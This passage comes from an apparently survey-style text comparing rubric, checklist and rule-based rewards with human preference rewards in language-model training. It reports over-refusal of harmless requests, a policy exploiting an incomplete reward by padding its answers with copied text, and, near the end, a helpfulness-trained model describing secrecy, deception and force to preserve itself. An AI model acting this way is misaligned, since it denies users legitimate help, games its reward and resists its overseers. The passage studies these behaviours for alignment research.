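Comparisons are quick to collect and rules are easier to inspect, so several recent methods try to derive rules from comparisons. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed a language model a prompt with a preferred reply and a rejected one, and asked it for a rubric, a set of criteria that explain the preference. Some criteria are explicit requirements of the prompt, such as "fewer than two paragraphs", and others are general qualities, such as a consistent tone. They then asked the same model to choose between the replies using its rubric, and discarded the rubric if the model chose the rejected reply.

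After this filtering, they trained one model to write a rubric from the prompt alone and a second to compare replies using that rubric. Automated graders do all the judging in this method. Many of the preferences it starts from are also automatic, because existing reward models ranked the scientific and medical answers.

The filter is weak when a prompt has only two replies, because an irrelevant rubric still passes half the time if the model using it picks at random. Even a good rubric that passes may not describe the rater's reasons. If a rater picked the warm reply about savings, a rubric about friendliness and a rubric about directness would both reproduce the choice.

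The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 70.1% across ten tests, compared with 61.7% for the best rival of about the same size. The rivals were graders that reason about two replies before choosing one, not ordinary reward models that output a score. More than three quarters of the lead came from five tests of instruction-following, in which a reply typically loses because it ignores a stated requirement. For two of these, Liu and colleagues built the pairs, each with one reply that met every constraint and one that didn't. As in Sparrow's test, written rules largely determined the correct answer. On HelpSteer3, a more general test of preferences, the lead was only 1.8 points.

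A second result comes closer to isolating the rubric's effect. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite averaged 64.9% accuracy when it chose between replies directly and 71.3% when it had a rubric from OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. Nearly half of the gain came from one test of precise instructions, where accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5%. On RewardBench's easier chat comparisons, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 79.6%. Some of the gain may have come from the second model's help. The results differ between tests probably because a rubric helps the grader check requirements it might overlook, but can distract it from a fairly obvious difference in quality when there are no such requirements.

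There is less evidence that such rubrics beat ordinary reward models. On RewardBench's easier and harder chat comparisons, Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model scored 88.2 and 74.1. The weighted-preference model from *HelpSteer2-Preference* scored 97.8 and 83.5, but it was nearly nine times as large. A fair test would compare Liu and colleagues' model with the same small model fine-tuned on the same preferences without rubrics. The main results include the small model only before any such training, when it scored 57.7.

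Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AutoRule*, derived one fixed list of rules for all prompts. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 explained the preferred choice in 256 comparisons, extracted rule-like statements from its own reasoning and merged the duplicates, which left 1–2% of the statements. A smaller model, Llama-3-8B, then checked each reply against each rule. Wang and Xiong used the share of rules satisfied as a reward and added it to the score of an ordinary reward model, so the rules supplement overall judgements.

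They report good agreement between individual rules and preferences, especially on MT-Bench, where human experts made the choices. But they counted only the pairs in which a rule separated the two replies. Suppose a rule separates 5% of pairs and favours the preferred reply in 80% of those. Its agreement is 80%, but its accuracy over all pairs is only 51.5% if the rest are decided by random guessing.

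Wang and Xiong also ran the grader 100 times on each of 36 replies, at a setting that makes its answers fairly random, to see how often it gave the more common of its two answers. The averages were 83.6% and 82.5% for rules from the two datasets. The lowest possible score on this measure is 50%, and they describe these results as a high degree of consistency. With an average of 83.6%, two runs could disagree about the same rule and reply up to 27% of the time. Averaging over a list of rules would remove some of this noise.

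### Accuracy and value for training

A reward built from written criteria can be good because its verdicts follow the criteria faithfully, because they match people's preferences, or because they help train a better policy. Suppose a rubric for the question about £20,000 gives credit for mentioning a qualified adviser. If raters care about other things, a grader could apply this rubric perfectly and still predict their preferences no better than chance. A grader that ignored the rubric and chose the longer reply might predict them better. Even if raters did like the mention of an adviser, a policy could soon learn to add it to every reply, and the criterion would then no longer distinguish good replies from bad ones.

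Llama 2 shows that a reward model can become more useful with little gain in accuracy. When Meta added the loss term that used raters' safety labels, the safety model's accuracy on comparisons rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but the share of unsafe replies that scored below 0.5 rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. Accuracy on comparisons depends only on which reply scores higher, so it can stay nearly the same when the scores themselves change. The change in scores matters a great deal for Llama 2's reward, which depends on a fixed safety threshold.

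The same distinction matters when a developer uses a reward model to filter training data. Wang and colleagues' rating model predicts helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, so a developer can discard every reply below 3. Their most accurate preference model scored RewardBench replies between −33.5 and 2.65, with no fixed point to use as a cutoff.

Accuracy can also decline once training begins, because the policy starts to write replies unlike those in the test. Wu and colleagues, for instance, didn't use their reward models to score ChatGPT's answers, because the models had been trained on answers from a much smaller system. Meta found that accuracy could fall quickly as Llama 2 changed, so it collected new comparisons from the latest version before each round of training.

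## Models trained on each kind of judgement and then compared

Testing a reward model on stored replies gives only indirect evidence about the policy it will train. A more direct approach is to train one policy on each kind of judgement and compare their outputs. Few groups have done this with human raters, and most of those also changed something besides the question the raters answered.

### Marked errors against chosen answers

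Wu and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large, a small language model, on 1,000 human-written answers. They then trained one copy of this model with their three reward models for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, and another with the reward model fitted to workers' overall choices. They ran each kind of training three times. Workers from the group that had supplied the training labels then judged answers to 200 test questions.

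The workers found fewer factual errors after either kind of training, and fewest after fine-grained training. Preference training also had a side effect, because it left more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text than the starting model had produced. The fine-grained reward models found much the same pattern on the full test set:

| Policy | Sub-sentences flagged as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Sentences flagged as factual errors | Completeness score |
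|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.7% | 25.1% | −0.053 |
| Trained on overall preferences | 51.8% | 21.9% | 0.101 |
| Trained on fine-grained feedback | 48.7% | 18.4% | 0.139 |

These figures probably make the fine-grained policy look better than it is, because it was trained to score well on the same three models. When human workers compared the answers directly, they found the fine-grained policy's answer more complete than the preference policy's in 19.5% of cases, less complete in 9.5%, and equally complete in 71%.

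The overall verdict was closer. Workers rated the fine-grained policy's answer better than the preference policy's in 30.5% of examples, worse in 24.5%, and tied in 45%. On 200 questions that is 61 wins to 49, and two equally good policies would produce a split at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time. Still, workers did not favour the preference policy, even though it was trained on this kind of overall verdict. Its reward model may have been too inaccurate to help much, since it predicted workers' choices only 57.2% of the time.

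Whether the fine-grained policy did better on all three error types also depended on the weights. When Wu and colleagues raised the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.4, answers became about a quarter shorter and the share of sub-sentences flagged as irrelevant fell to 36.3%. But the share of sentences flagged as false rose to 24.0%, above the preference policy's 21.9%, and completeness fell well below the starting model's.

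A further problem is that the two policies received their rewards at different times. The relevance and factual rewards arrived after each segment, while the preference reward arrived once, at the end. The experiment on toxic language shows how much timing can matter. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 against Perspective, a toxicity classifier that had learned from human labels. One version received a single reward for the whole text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in the toxicity score that the sentence caused. If $T_j$ is the score after $j$ sentences and the text has $L$ sentences, these rewards add up to

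$$\sum_{j=1}^{L}(T_{j-1}-T_j)=T_0-T_L.$$

The intermediate scores cancel, so the total depends only on the toxicity of the finished text, as the single reward does. The two versions therefore differed only in when the policy received the reward.

For each prompt, the researchers sampled four continuations and recorded the toxicity score of the most toxic one. These scores averaged 0.192 for the original GPT-2, 0.130 after training with one reward per text, and 0.081 after training with one reward per sentence. Sentence-level rewards reduced toxicity nearly twice as much as whole-text rewards, and kept the text more fluent by an automatic measure.

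A similar effect could account for much of the improvement in relevance and factual accuracy in the question-answering experiment. It is less likely to explain the improvement in completeness, because the completeness reward also arrived only at the end of the answer, though the factual reward may have helped indirectly by encouraging the policy to draw more on the source passages. Giving all three rewards only at the end of each answer would distinguish the effect of timing from that of judging each kind of error separately.

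### Adding rules to a preference reward

DeepMind's experiments with Sparrow come closer to changing only the reward. Glaese and colleagues trained several policies from Chinchilla, without web search or reranking, and varied the reward and the training conversations. Raters liked the replies of the policy trained on the preference reward alone much more than those of prompted Chinchilla without this training, but the policy also broke rules more often under adversarial probing. Adding the rule reward lowered the violation rate.

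Violations also fell when the researchers added hostile questions to the training conversations, some written by people and some by a language model prompted to write them. The policy trained with both the changed reward and the hostile questions had the lowest violation rate, and raters still clearly preferred it to the prompted Chinchilla. A developer who sees a policy break rules may therefore need harder training prompts as well as a different reward.

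These experiments support adding rule judgements to overall judgements, but they provide less evidence about using rules alone. Glaese and colleagues point out that an agent that always replies "I can't answer that" is perfectly harmless, and a reward for harmlessness alone could easily produce one. Sparrow's list offers some protection against this because a few of its rules require the model to be helpful by answering the question and staying on topic.

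The full version of Sparrow, which used search and chose among eight candidate replies, broke the targeted rule in 8% of attempts to make it do so. The attempts covered 18 of the 23 rules, and the person who made each attempt also judged whether it had succeeded.

Five rules showed no improvement: those against stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults. Glaese and colleagues suggest three causes. Sparrow often found web pages that convincingly supported medical or financial answers, or even stereotypes. The researchers had also collected less data on these rules, to protect raters from distressing material. Preference raters who didn't know the rules may also have favoured replies that broke them.

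The last explanation would mean the two parts of the reward worked against each other. Someone who asks about a rash wants an answer, and a rater who doesn't know the rule on medical advice will probably prefer the reply that gives one. Training preference raters on the rules might fix this, but it would make them somewhat less independent. The shortage of data is harder to fix, because examples are often unpleasant to collect for the rules that need them most.

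Raters also judge one conversation at a time, so neither kind of judgement can reveal a bias that only shows up across many conversations. A model could follow the rule against stereotypes in every reply and still have such a bias. Winogender tests how a model resolves pronouns in sentences about occupations, and scores its bias from 0 (no bias) to 1 (always choosing the stereotype). Sparrow's score rose from 0.06 to 0.10 after reinforcement learning. On ambiguous questions in another test, its average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10. Much of that increase seems to have come from the trained model answering "I don't know" less often.

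### Rules checked by a grader against scores from raters

In OpenAI's 2024 experiments, Mu and colleagues compared a reward built from a grader's rule checks with one learned from people's scores for whole replies. They began with a helpfulness reward model they had trained on human comparisons that contained no unsafe requests. The new reward had to teach the policy when and how to refuse.

For each reply, the grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The method also multiplies the relevant probabilities to estimate how well the reply fits each of five classes, which range from ideal to disallowed. Depending on whether the policy should comply, refuse firmly or decline gently, this gives 18 to 23 numbers, or features. The total reward is

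$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y)=R_{\text{help}}(x,y)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\phi_i(x,y),$$

where $R_{\text{help}}$ is the helpfulness score, $\phi_i$ is a feature and $w_i$ is its weight.

To set the weights, the researchers had a language model write four replies to each prompt. For a request that the policy should refuse, these might be an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one reply with the forbidden content. The written rules determine which reply in any pair is better, and the fitting procedure minimises

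$$\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_{\text{worse}})-R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_{\text{better}})\big).$$

The loss is zero once the better reply leads by at least one point. If the helpfulness model gives bomb-making instructions a score of 3 and a brief refusal a score of 1, the rule part must score the refusal at least 3 points higher than the instructions. The weights adjust to how much higher the helpfulness model scores the wrong reply. Sparrow's reward had no step for this adjustment. Because there are so few weights, about 300 prompts for each type of response were enough to fit them.

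For the human baseline, experienced annotators scored four replies to each prompt from 1 to 7. A perfect refusal of a dangerous request got a 7, and a reply with disallowed content got a 1. The researchers turned these scores into comparisons, added them to the helpfulness data and trained a conventional reward model. Members of the research team then judged the resulting policies without knowing which was which:

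| Policy trained on | Replies without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness data and raters' 1-to-7 scores | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness data and rules checked by a grader | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The policy trained on raters' scores produced no disallowed content in this test, but it refused about one in seven harmless requests, such as a question about how to steal a base in baseball. The rule-based policy answered nearly all the harmless requests but produced some disallowed content.

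The 97.3% understates that risk because 283 of the 353 test prompts were harmless. On 790 unsafe requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the grader found disallowed content in 4.0% of the rule-based policy's replies, 0.2% of those from the policy trained on raters' scores, and 30.7% of those from a model with no safety training.

How often the policy trained on raters' scores refused harmless prompts also depends on the prompts. It refused only 4.5% of XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words in them. XSTest supplied 198 of the 283 harmless prompts in the human evaluation. If the policy refused the same share of them there, it must have refused about 40% of the other 85, which came from real chats that a moderation filter had flagged. Its over-refusal was probably concentrated in borderline requests like these.

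Mu and colleagues summarise each policy with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two percentages in the table. The rule-based policy scored 97.1, the one trained only on helpfulness 95.8 and the one trained on raters' scores 91.7. Because F1 weights the two kinds of failure equally, the helpfulness-only policy outranked the one trained on raters' scores, which was the safest, despite giving disallowed content in almost a third of its replies to unsafe WildChat requests. A developer who worries more about disallowed content than about refusals of harmless requests could reasonably prefer the policy trained on raters' scores.

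A run with a smaller policy is stronger evidence for rules than the main result. The researchers set large weights by hand, which made the policy more cautious. It avoided disallowed content in 98.6% of replies, compared with 99.3% for a policy of the same size trained on raters' scores, but it refused only 12.3% of harmless requests, compared with 24.7%. So the rule-based method can reduce over-refusals with little loss of safety.

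### Why the OpenAI comparison is not a clean test

The annotators worked from the same content and behaviour policy that the rules expressed. Their instructions listed what made a refusal good or bad, so in effect they applied the rules themselves and gave one overall judgement. The experiment therefore compares two ways of turning written rules into a reward. Raters who simply chose the reply they liked might have produced a very different model.

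The instructions also left some points to annotators' own judgement. In one experiment, some annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users outside the US.

The raters' data also had a more serious gap. Only a third of the data for harmless requests included a badly rated refusal, so well-rated refusals of dangerous requests outnumbered badly rated ones three to one. The reward model scored refusals of harmless requests almost the same as helpful answers, and the first policy that Mu and colleagues trained on the data refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. To fix this, they replaced one imperfect reply to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The figures above come from the corrected data, but some of the remaining over-refusal may reflect which replies the raters happened to see.

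This problem is partly a reason to use rules. A developer who relies on comparisons may not discover such a shortage until after training. The grader checks every reply the policy writes during training, so it can penalise the first needless refusal.

The experiment also changed the judge, since people scored the whole replies and a grader model checked the propositions. Smaller grader models led to more over-refusal. Having people check the propositions, or a grader model give the 1-to-7 scores, would show whether the advantage came from the separate rules or from the judge.

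Finally, the policies had imitated different sets of ideal replies before reinforcement learning. Annotators chose or wrote one set, and a language model wrote the other. In the smaller policies, imitating the machine-written replies without any rule reward raised the share of replies free of disallowed content from 84.9% to 89.2%. Adding the rule reward raised it to 94.5%, so nearly half of the safety gain came from imitating those replies.

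### One comparison or two

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested a coarser split, between helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowd workers first labelled a reply safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked replies to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For comparison, workers also gave a single overall preference between replies from the first round of the project.

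Workers agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons, 66.5% of safety comparisons and 61.7% of overall comparisons. If there were no ties and either reply was equally likely to win, chance-corrected agreement would be about 0.38, 0.33 and 0.23. The researchers also inspected a tenth of the labels. They approved at least 90% when workers judged helpfulness and safety separately, and fewer than 80% when workers gave one overall preference. Some of the overall preferences they rejected may reflect different priorities rather than mistakes.

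Dai and colleagues trained policies on both sets of labels, starting from Alpaca-7B. The policy trained on overall preferences became clearly more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than that of the policy trained on separate judgements. The training method differed too. With one overall reward the algorithm simply maximises it, while Safe RLHF maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm:

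$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\big[-J_R(\theta)+\lambda J_C(\theta)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, $J_R$ is its average helpfulness score and $J_C$ is the amount by which its average harm score exceeds the limit. $\lambda$ rises while the policy is over the limit, which increases the penalty for harm, and falls once the policy is under it, so that helpfulness counts for more.

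Some of the benefit came from this adjustment. When the researchers kept the separate judgements but fixed the weight on harm in advance, none of the seven weights they tried matched the adaptive method. Very high or low weights improved one dimension at the expense of the other, and moderate weights also fell short. But the adaptive method needs a separate score for harm, which a single overall preference doesn't supply, so asking two questions helped partly by making a better training method possible.

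After three rounds, human raters judged 2.5% of the policy's replies to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 53.1% for Alpaca-7B, though the later rounds also added prompts from researchers who had looked for weaknesses in the policy. The comparison with overall preferences used only first-round replies, so it can't show how well either kind of label would have worked with the added prompts.

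### Checklists against reward models

More recent comparisons mostly use graders for both training and testing. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes one such controlled comparison. The researchers took 130,000 instructions from WildChat and had a large model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write a checklist for each one. The model was first shown several replies of varying quality, then listed the ways a reply could fail and weighted each item by importance.

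The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two replies to each instruction. The large model scored each reply on each item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores to reduce noise. Where a program could check an item, such as whether a word appeared, they averaged its result with the large model's score. The reply with the higher weighted total was labelled as chosen and the other as rejected. The researchers then trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not require running reinforcement learning against a reward model.

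Other versions of the policy went through the same kind of training but used a different method to pick the winning reply. One used Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and another used ArmoRM, both ready-made reward models. A third used the same large grader, which gave each reply a single overall score without a checklist.

| What chose the better reply | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
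|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 75.0 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 75.8 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 73.8 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Grader, one overall score | 73.0 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Grader with checklist | 77.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The first three benchmarks test whether replies satisfy constraints, and the last two measure how often replies to more general requests beat those of another model. Only the checklist version improved on all five. It did best on the constraint tests, though its lead over ArmoRM on InFoBench was small, and on IFEval's strictest measure it beat the untrained policy by only 0.1 points. The Skywork version did better on both general benchmarks, leading by 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, or 4.4 after a correction for length. The title's claim holds more for explicit instructions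 than for general quality.

The two versions that used the same grader give better evidence about the effect of splitting up the judgement. Training on the grader's overall scores made the policy worse on every benchmark, slightly on some and clearly on others, while training on its checklist scores made the policy better. A request for a Spanish translation suggests why. The grader gave an overall score of 100 both to a correct translation and to a jumble of several languages, but when it was asked about each checklist item, its scores averaged 95.2 for the correct translation and 0 for the jumble.

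The checklist version also used the programs, but they don't explain the whole difference. Without them, it scored 73.8 on FollowBench, compared with 70.3 for the version trained on overall scores. The choice of training pairs may also have helped it, because the researchers kept the pairs with the largest difference on at least one item. These can include pairs that differ sharply in one respect but have similar totals.

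The comparison with the reward models is less even, because they were much smaller than the grader and other developers had trained them on different data. Training a reward model on human preferences over the same WildChat replies would have been a fairer test of overall judgements.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* also shows that a reward can be less accurate at comparing replies and still train a better policy. On RewardBench's difficult chat comparisons, Skywork was right 89.9% of the time and the checklist reward 80.7%, yet the checklist reward produced the better policy on three of the five benchmarks. On safety comparisons, Skywork scored 93.0% and the checklist reward 71.4%. A checklist written from the user's instruction mostly checks whether the reply did what the user wanted, so a reply that gives a user the weapon instructions they requested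 may satisfy every item. The researchers say their method is no substitute for safety training.

There is less human evidence on policies trained this way. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes a small blinded test of a policy trained on rewards specified for each prompt. By majority vote, human annotators preferred the trained policy to its starting model in 50.7% of cases and preferred the starting model in 8.7%. Four automated graders also favoured the trained policy, but called fewer ties than the human annotators did. The annotators were not experts. The starting model had no preference training, so the result supports the method but does not show how it compares with training on overall judgements.

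*JudgmentBench* (2026) points out that specialist fields such as law and medicine lack a dataset in which the same experts both apply rubrics and state preferences on the same tasks. Without one, a difference between two policies may come from different experts or tasks rather than from the kind of judgement.

### Training on both signals

Every system in these studies that used human rule or safety labels for reinforcement learning also used some form of comparison. Sparrow's experiments show that rules add something to a preference reward, but the evidence on how much a preference reward adds to rules is weaker.

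Mu and colleagues used their smaller policies to test adding the rule reward to two reward models. With the model trained on raters' safety scores, over-refusal fell from 24.7% to 8.3%, while the share of replies without disallowed content fell from 99.3% to 96.2%. With the model trained on outdated safety data, over-refusal fell by about 10 percentage points and the policy became slightly safer. Rules can therefore correct a reward model trained on unbalanced or outdated human labels without the data being relabelled.

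Raters' safety data added little once the rules were in place. The policy trained with only the rules and the helpfulness model refused 6.3% of harmless requests and avoided disallowed content in 94.5% of replies. The policy also trained with the raters' safety data refused 8.3% of harmless requests and avoided disallowed content in 96.2% of replies. Differences this small could be due to chance.

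In another run, the researchers used only the rules, without the preference score, on safety-related prompts. Over-refusal rose from 6.3% to 8.7%, again a difference that chance could explain. The policy still received the preference score on all other prompts, so this run doesn't show that rules could replace preferences. Refusals are also a favourable case for rules, because their good and bad features are easy to list. For tasks like essay writing, Mu and colleagues suggest using rules for definite requirements, such as avoiding slang, and human preferences for qualities like coherence, but they left this to future work.

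Comparisons may help even within a single dimension. Dai and colleagues trained their harm model on both safe-or-unsafe labels and rankings of which reply was more harmful. When they replaced it with a classifier trained only to tell safe replies from unsafe ones, harmlessness improved much less. This is probably because the rankings distinguish degrees of harm among unsafe replies, so the policy earns reward for becoming less harmful before it becomes safe. The adaptive method also needs the labels, because they set the point at which a reply counts as safe.

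A checklist can also include a broad judgement. In early runs of the checklist experiment, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response. The researchers then added one item, with the maximum weight, to every list to check whether the reply addressed the request directly, without irrelevant material, and suited its context. This item is much closer to an overall judgement than an item about whether a word appears, and it covers a fault that the other items had missed.

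*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) combines the two kinds of judgement in a different order. One model writes a rubric for the prompt, and a second model, the judge, reads it and picks the better of two replies. In one form of training, the judge sees each pair in both orders, because graders can favour a reply for its position. The policy then learns from these choices. A developer can read the rubric to see what the judge was supposed to consider, but the choice is a single verdict that doesn't record which criterion decided it.

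## Evidence on inputs that no rule anticipated

A list of rules can fail to anticipate a reply in three ways. A rule may cover the subject but leave unclear whether it applies, as when the model plays a stockbroker in a story set in 1928 and the character recommends railway shares. A reply may have a fault that no rule names, such as describing American retirement accounts that the user can't open. Or a rule may clearly apply but give a bad result. If the woman with £20,000 is about to send it to an obvious fraudster, the most useful reply is "don't", which a rule against financial advice would arguably forbid.

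Evidence about one of these problems doesn't apply to the others. A reward model that applies the financial-advice rule sensibly to the stockbroker story may still fail to mark down the American accounts. Most tests from 2025 and 2026 concern unfamiliar situations or newly written rules, where the model is given the standard it should apply. There is less evidence on unlisted faults, and very little on rules that give bad results.

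### New situations and newly written rules

Participants in Sparrow's adversarial probing had to invent their own ways to make it break a rule, so each conversation tested an existing rule in a somewhat new situation. The finished system broke the targeted rule in 8% of attempts. That average is a weak guide to hard cases because nobody selected for situations that the rule's wording leaves unclear. A participant testing the rule against financial advice, for example, could simply ask which shares to buy.

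Better wording can make verdicts on new situations more consistent. He and colleagues rewrote rules that graders interpreted in different ways, then compared the old and new versions on 5,000 scenarios they had held back. They list successful revisions, which reduced the variation in verdicts without changing the rules' meaning much, so the list doesn't show how often rewriting helps. Even when graders agree about a new scenario, they may all be reading the rule in a way the developer didn't intend.

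Applying a rule that the reward model has never seen is harder. *RewardAnything* introduces 200 principles about the content, structure, tone, logic and style of replies, 150 for training and 50 for testing. Ten language models wrote replies to each test prompt, and four graders ranked the replies by how well they followed the principle. Two people then checked each consensus ranking, and only the 1,002 that both accepted were kept.

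The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 67.4% for a version trained and tested without principles. The principles therefore helped a lot, especially on coding prompts, where accuracy without them was only 57.5%. But the version without principles still had more than half of the first model's advantage over guessing, possibly because the stronger language models wrote replies that were better in general and also followed the principle more closely.

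The training labels and the test answers came from the same kind of grader consensus, so the reward model may have partly learned these graders' habits. GPT-4.1, one of the four graders, scored 82.5% with no special training. Most of the principles also concern good writing, such as avoiding jargon, and all they share with Sparrow's rule against threats is that they are short written standards.

Two studies from 2026 test policies instead of reward models. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to train models to reason about principles that they first see in the prompt. This training reduced serious violations of principles held out of training and outperformed simply putting the principles in the model's standing instructions. The improvement extended to finance and medicine, which the training had not covered. A grader provided the training signal, and the method also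 worked when the grader was an earlier copy of the policy.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training that makes a model's behaviour more consistent with the rules it gives to explain that behaviour. The researchers trained on 756 examples from eight categories of request and held out two categories. Consistency improved on new requests from the familiar categories, on the held-out categories and on principles left out of training, although a model could still be consistent with a badly chosen rule.

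Criteria can also help in fields they were not written for. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) reports that rubrics derived from preferences about general conversation improved graders' accuracy in specialised domains, though only marginally on safety responses. Policies trained on rubrics show a similar pattern. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, ordinary rubric training raised the average score on seven other benchmarks by about six points. The exception was MedQA, a medical exam scored without a rubric, where the smaller policy lost 2.6 points and the larger one lost 0.2.

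### Faults missing from the list

Sparrow's developers based their rules on published research about the harms of language models, not on failures they had seen. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) calls principles written in anticipation of possible behaviour "general" and those drawn from experience with a particular model "contextual". Sparrow's harm rules were mostly general, and DeepMind later checked what the rules had missed.

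In 566 dialogues, participants tried to make the prompted Chinchilla model break the general rule against harm. Each participant rated the result, and two other people rated the dialogue against the general rule and every specific harm rule. Glaese and colleagues then found 36 dialogues that someone considered harmful but that the two raters had not both marked as breaking a specific rule. One of the researchers confirmed that 19 of these contained a harm that none of the specific rules covered.

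Half of the harms described involve killing, poisoning or suicide, including advice on how to do these things and a failure to mention a helpline. In one dialogue the model pretended to reveal a husband's private search history. Other faults were much milder, such as recommending white lies to spare people's feelings. One entry, racially motivated slander, seems close to Sparrow's existing rule against harmful generalisations about groups.

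Nineteen dialogues out of 566 is 3.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 5%. Glaese and colleagues describe 19 as a minimum. Their search would have missed any unlisted harm in a dialogue that both raters thought broke a listed rule. The 566 dialogues also include every failed attempt to provoke harm, so unlisted harms must make up a larger share of the dialogues in which something went wrong.

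This open-ended probing seldom provoked some of the listed faults, such as giving financial advice. Participants given a single rule to target provoked these faults more often. Separate raters judged whether the rule had been broken, so the difference can't come from participants grading their own attempts generously.

Suppose 500 people probe a model for any kind of harm, and one in a hundred thinks of asking for financial advice. The developer gets about five conversations on that subject to train on, whereas asking 50 people to target the rule on financial advice gives 50. But those 50 people are unlikely to discover that the model gives advice on poisoning. A developer who can afford both could use open-ended probing to find gaps in the list of rules and targeted probing to collect enough examples of each fault.

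The open-ended question in this study was still a yes-or-no rule judgement, though a very broad one. Raters who chose the better of two replies might also have rejected the poisoning advice, but nobody tested that on these dialogues. The developer also could not have determined from their choices which principle to add, because one preference can rest on unrelated or even conflicting reasons, as *Beyond Preferences* points out.

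### Taking one reward model away

Sparrow's 19 dialogues show that a list of rules can miss faults, but they don't show what happens when a developer trains a policy on an incomplete list. An experiment by Wu and colleagues can serve as a proxy for this. They trained their question-answering policy with all three fine-grained reward models, then repeated the training three times, leaving out a different model each time. They still used the omitted model to score the finished policy, and so measured a fault that the training reward no longer covered.

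| Reward models used in training | Sub-sentences with no relevance error | Sentences with no factual error | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 102 |
| All except relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 179 |
| All except factual accuracy | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 78 |
| All except completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 94 |

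When trained without the relevance reward model, the policy copied large amounts of text from the source passages. Its answers became about three quarters longer, and the share of sub-sentences free of relevance errors fell to less than half of the starting model's level. Training on the other two rewards alone therefore made relevance errors more common.

This follows from the reward formula. Suppose the policy adds a true but irrelevant sentence made of two sub-sentences. With all three models, the factual reward adds 0.5 and the relevance reward subtracts 0.6, so the sentence lowers the total by 0.1. Without the relevance model, the same sentence raises the total by 0.5 and may also raise the completeness score.

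Removing the factual model also did harm, as the policy tended to answer directly without drawing on the passages and made more factual errors than the starting model. Removing the completeness model did less harm, since completeness still ended slightly above its starting level. The harm from omitting a rule therefore depends on whether the remaining rules reward the fault it would have penalized. A developer who leaves out a rule against mentioning American retirement accounts may see little harm unless another rule rewards detail.

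Reward models produced these scores, and people didn't check them. There is some outside confirmation, because a standard word-matching score that compares the policy's answers with human-written ones fell from 44.3 to 38.5 when the relevance model was missing. The experiment is also artificial, because the researchers already knew which fault to measure. A developer who hadn't anticipated the fault would have seen a completeness score of 0.742 and might have thought that training had gone very well.

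The policy trained on workers' overall preferences had no separate relevance model either, yet its relevance errors rose by only about three percentage points on the test set. Workers could still penalise irrelevance through their choices. But the preference reward model was rather inaccurate, so its weak reward may have changed the policy less.

### How far overall judgements carry over

Overall judgements can sometimes reduce faults that raters never had the chance to reject. Mu and colleagues trained a policy on helpfulness data alone, which contained no requests for unsafe content, so no rater had marked down a dangerous answer. Reinforcement learning still raised the share of the medium-sized policy's replies that were free of disallowed content from 71.1% to 84.9%. Two column headings in the paper's raw results appear to be swapped for this policy, but the text confirms that safety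 improved.

Those percentages cover 588 requests that the policy should answer as well as 750 that it should refuse. If all the disallowed content came in reply to the 750, the policy produced it for about 52% of them before reinforcement learning and 27% after. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 2.7% to 4.4%, an increase that chance could explain, so the policy had not simply started refusing more requests of every kind.

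Mu and colleagues hypothesize that helpfulness data encourages politeness, and that politeness may go along with safety. One way to test this would be to remove differences in politeness from the helpfulness comparisons and see whether the safety gain disappears.

The gain was much smaller than a developer would need. Only 69.3% of the large helpfulness-only policy's replies to unsafe WildChat requests were free of disallowed content, according to the grader that checked the rules. Two other automated checkers rated 73.7% and 85.7% of the replies safe.

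Other faults may not improve at all. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked a policy trained on human helpfulness comparisons what it would do if others might take away something essential to its survival. Its reply included secrecy, deception and, if necessary, force. The researchers chose questions that this policy repeatedly handled badly, so the example doesn't show how common such answers were.

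A reward model trained on human judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness was clearly worse at spotting statements like these than one trained on principles written for the purpose. Raters who compare everyday conversations probably see few replies about an AI's own survival, and a reward model may not learn much about such replies from the raters' dislike of rude or dangerous answers.

### One general principle or many specific ones

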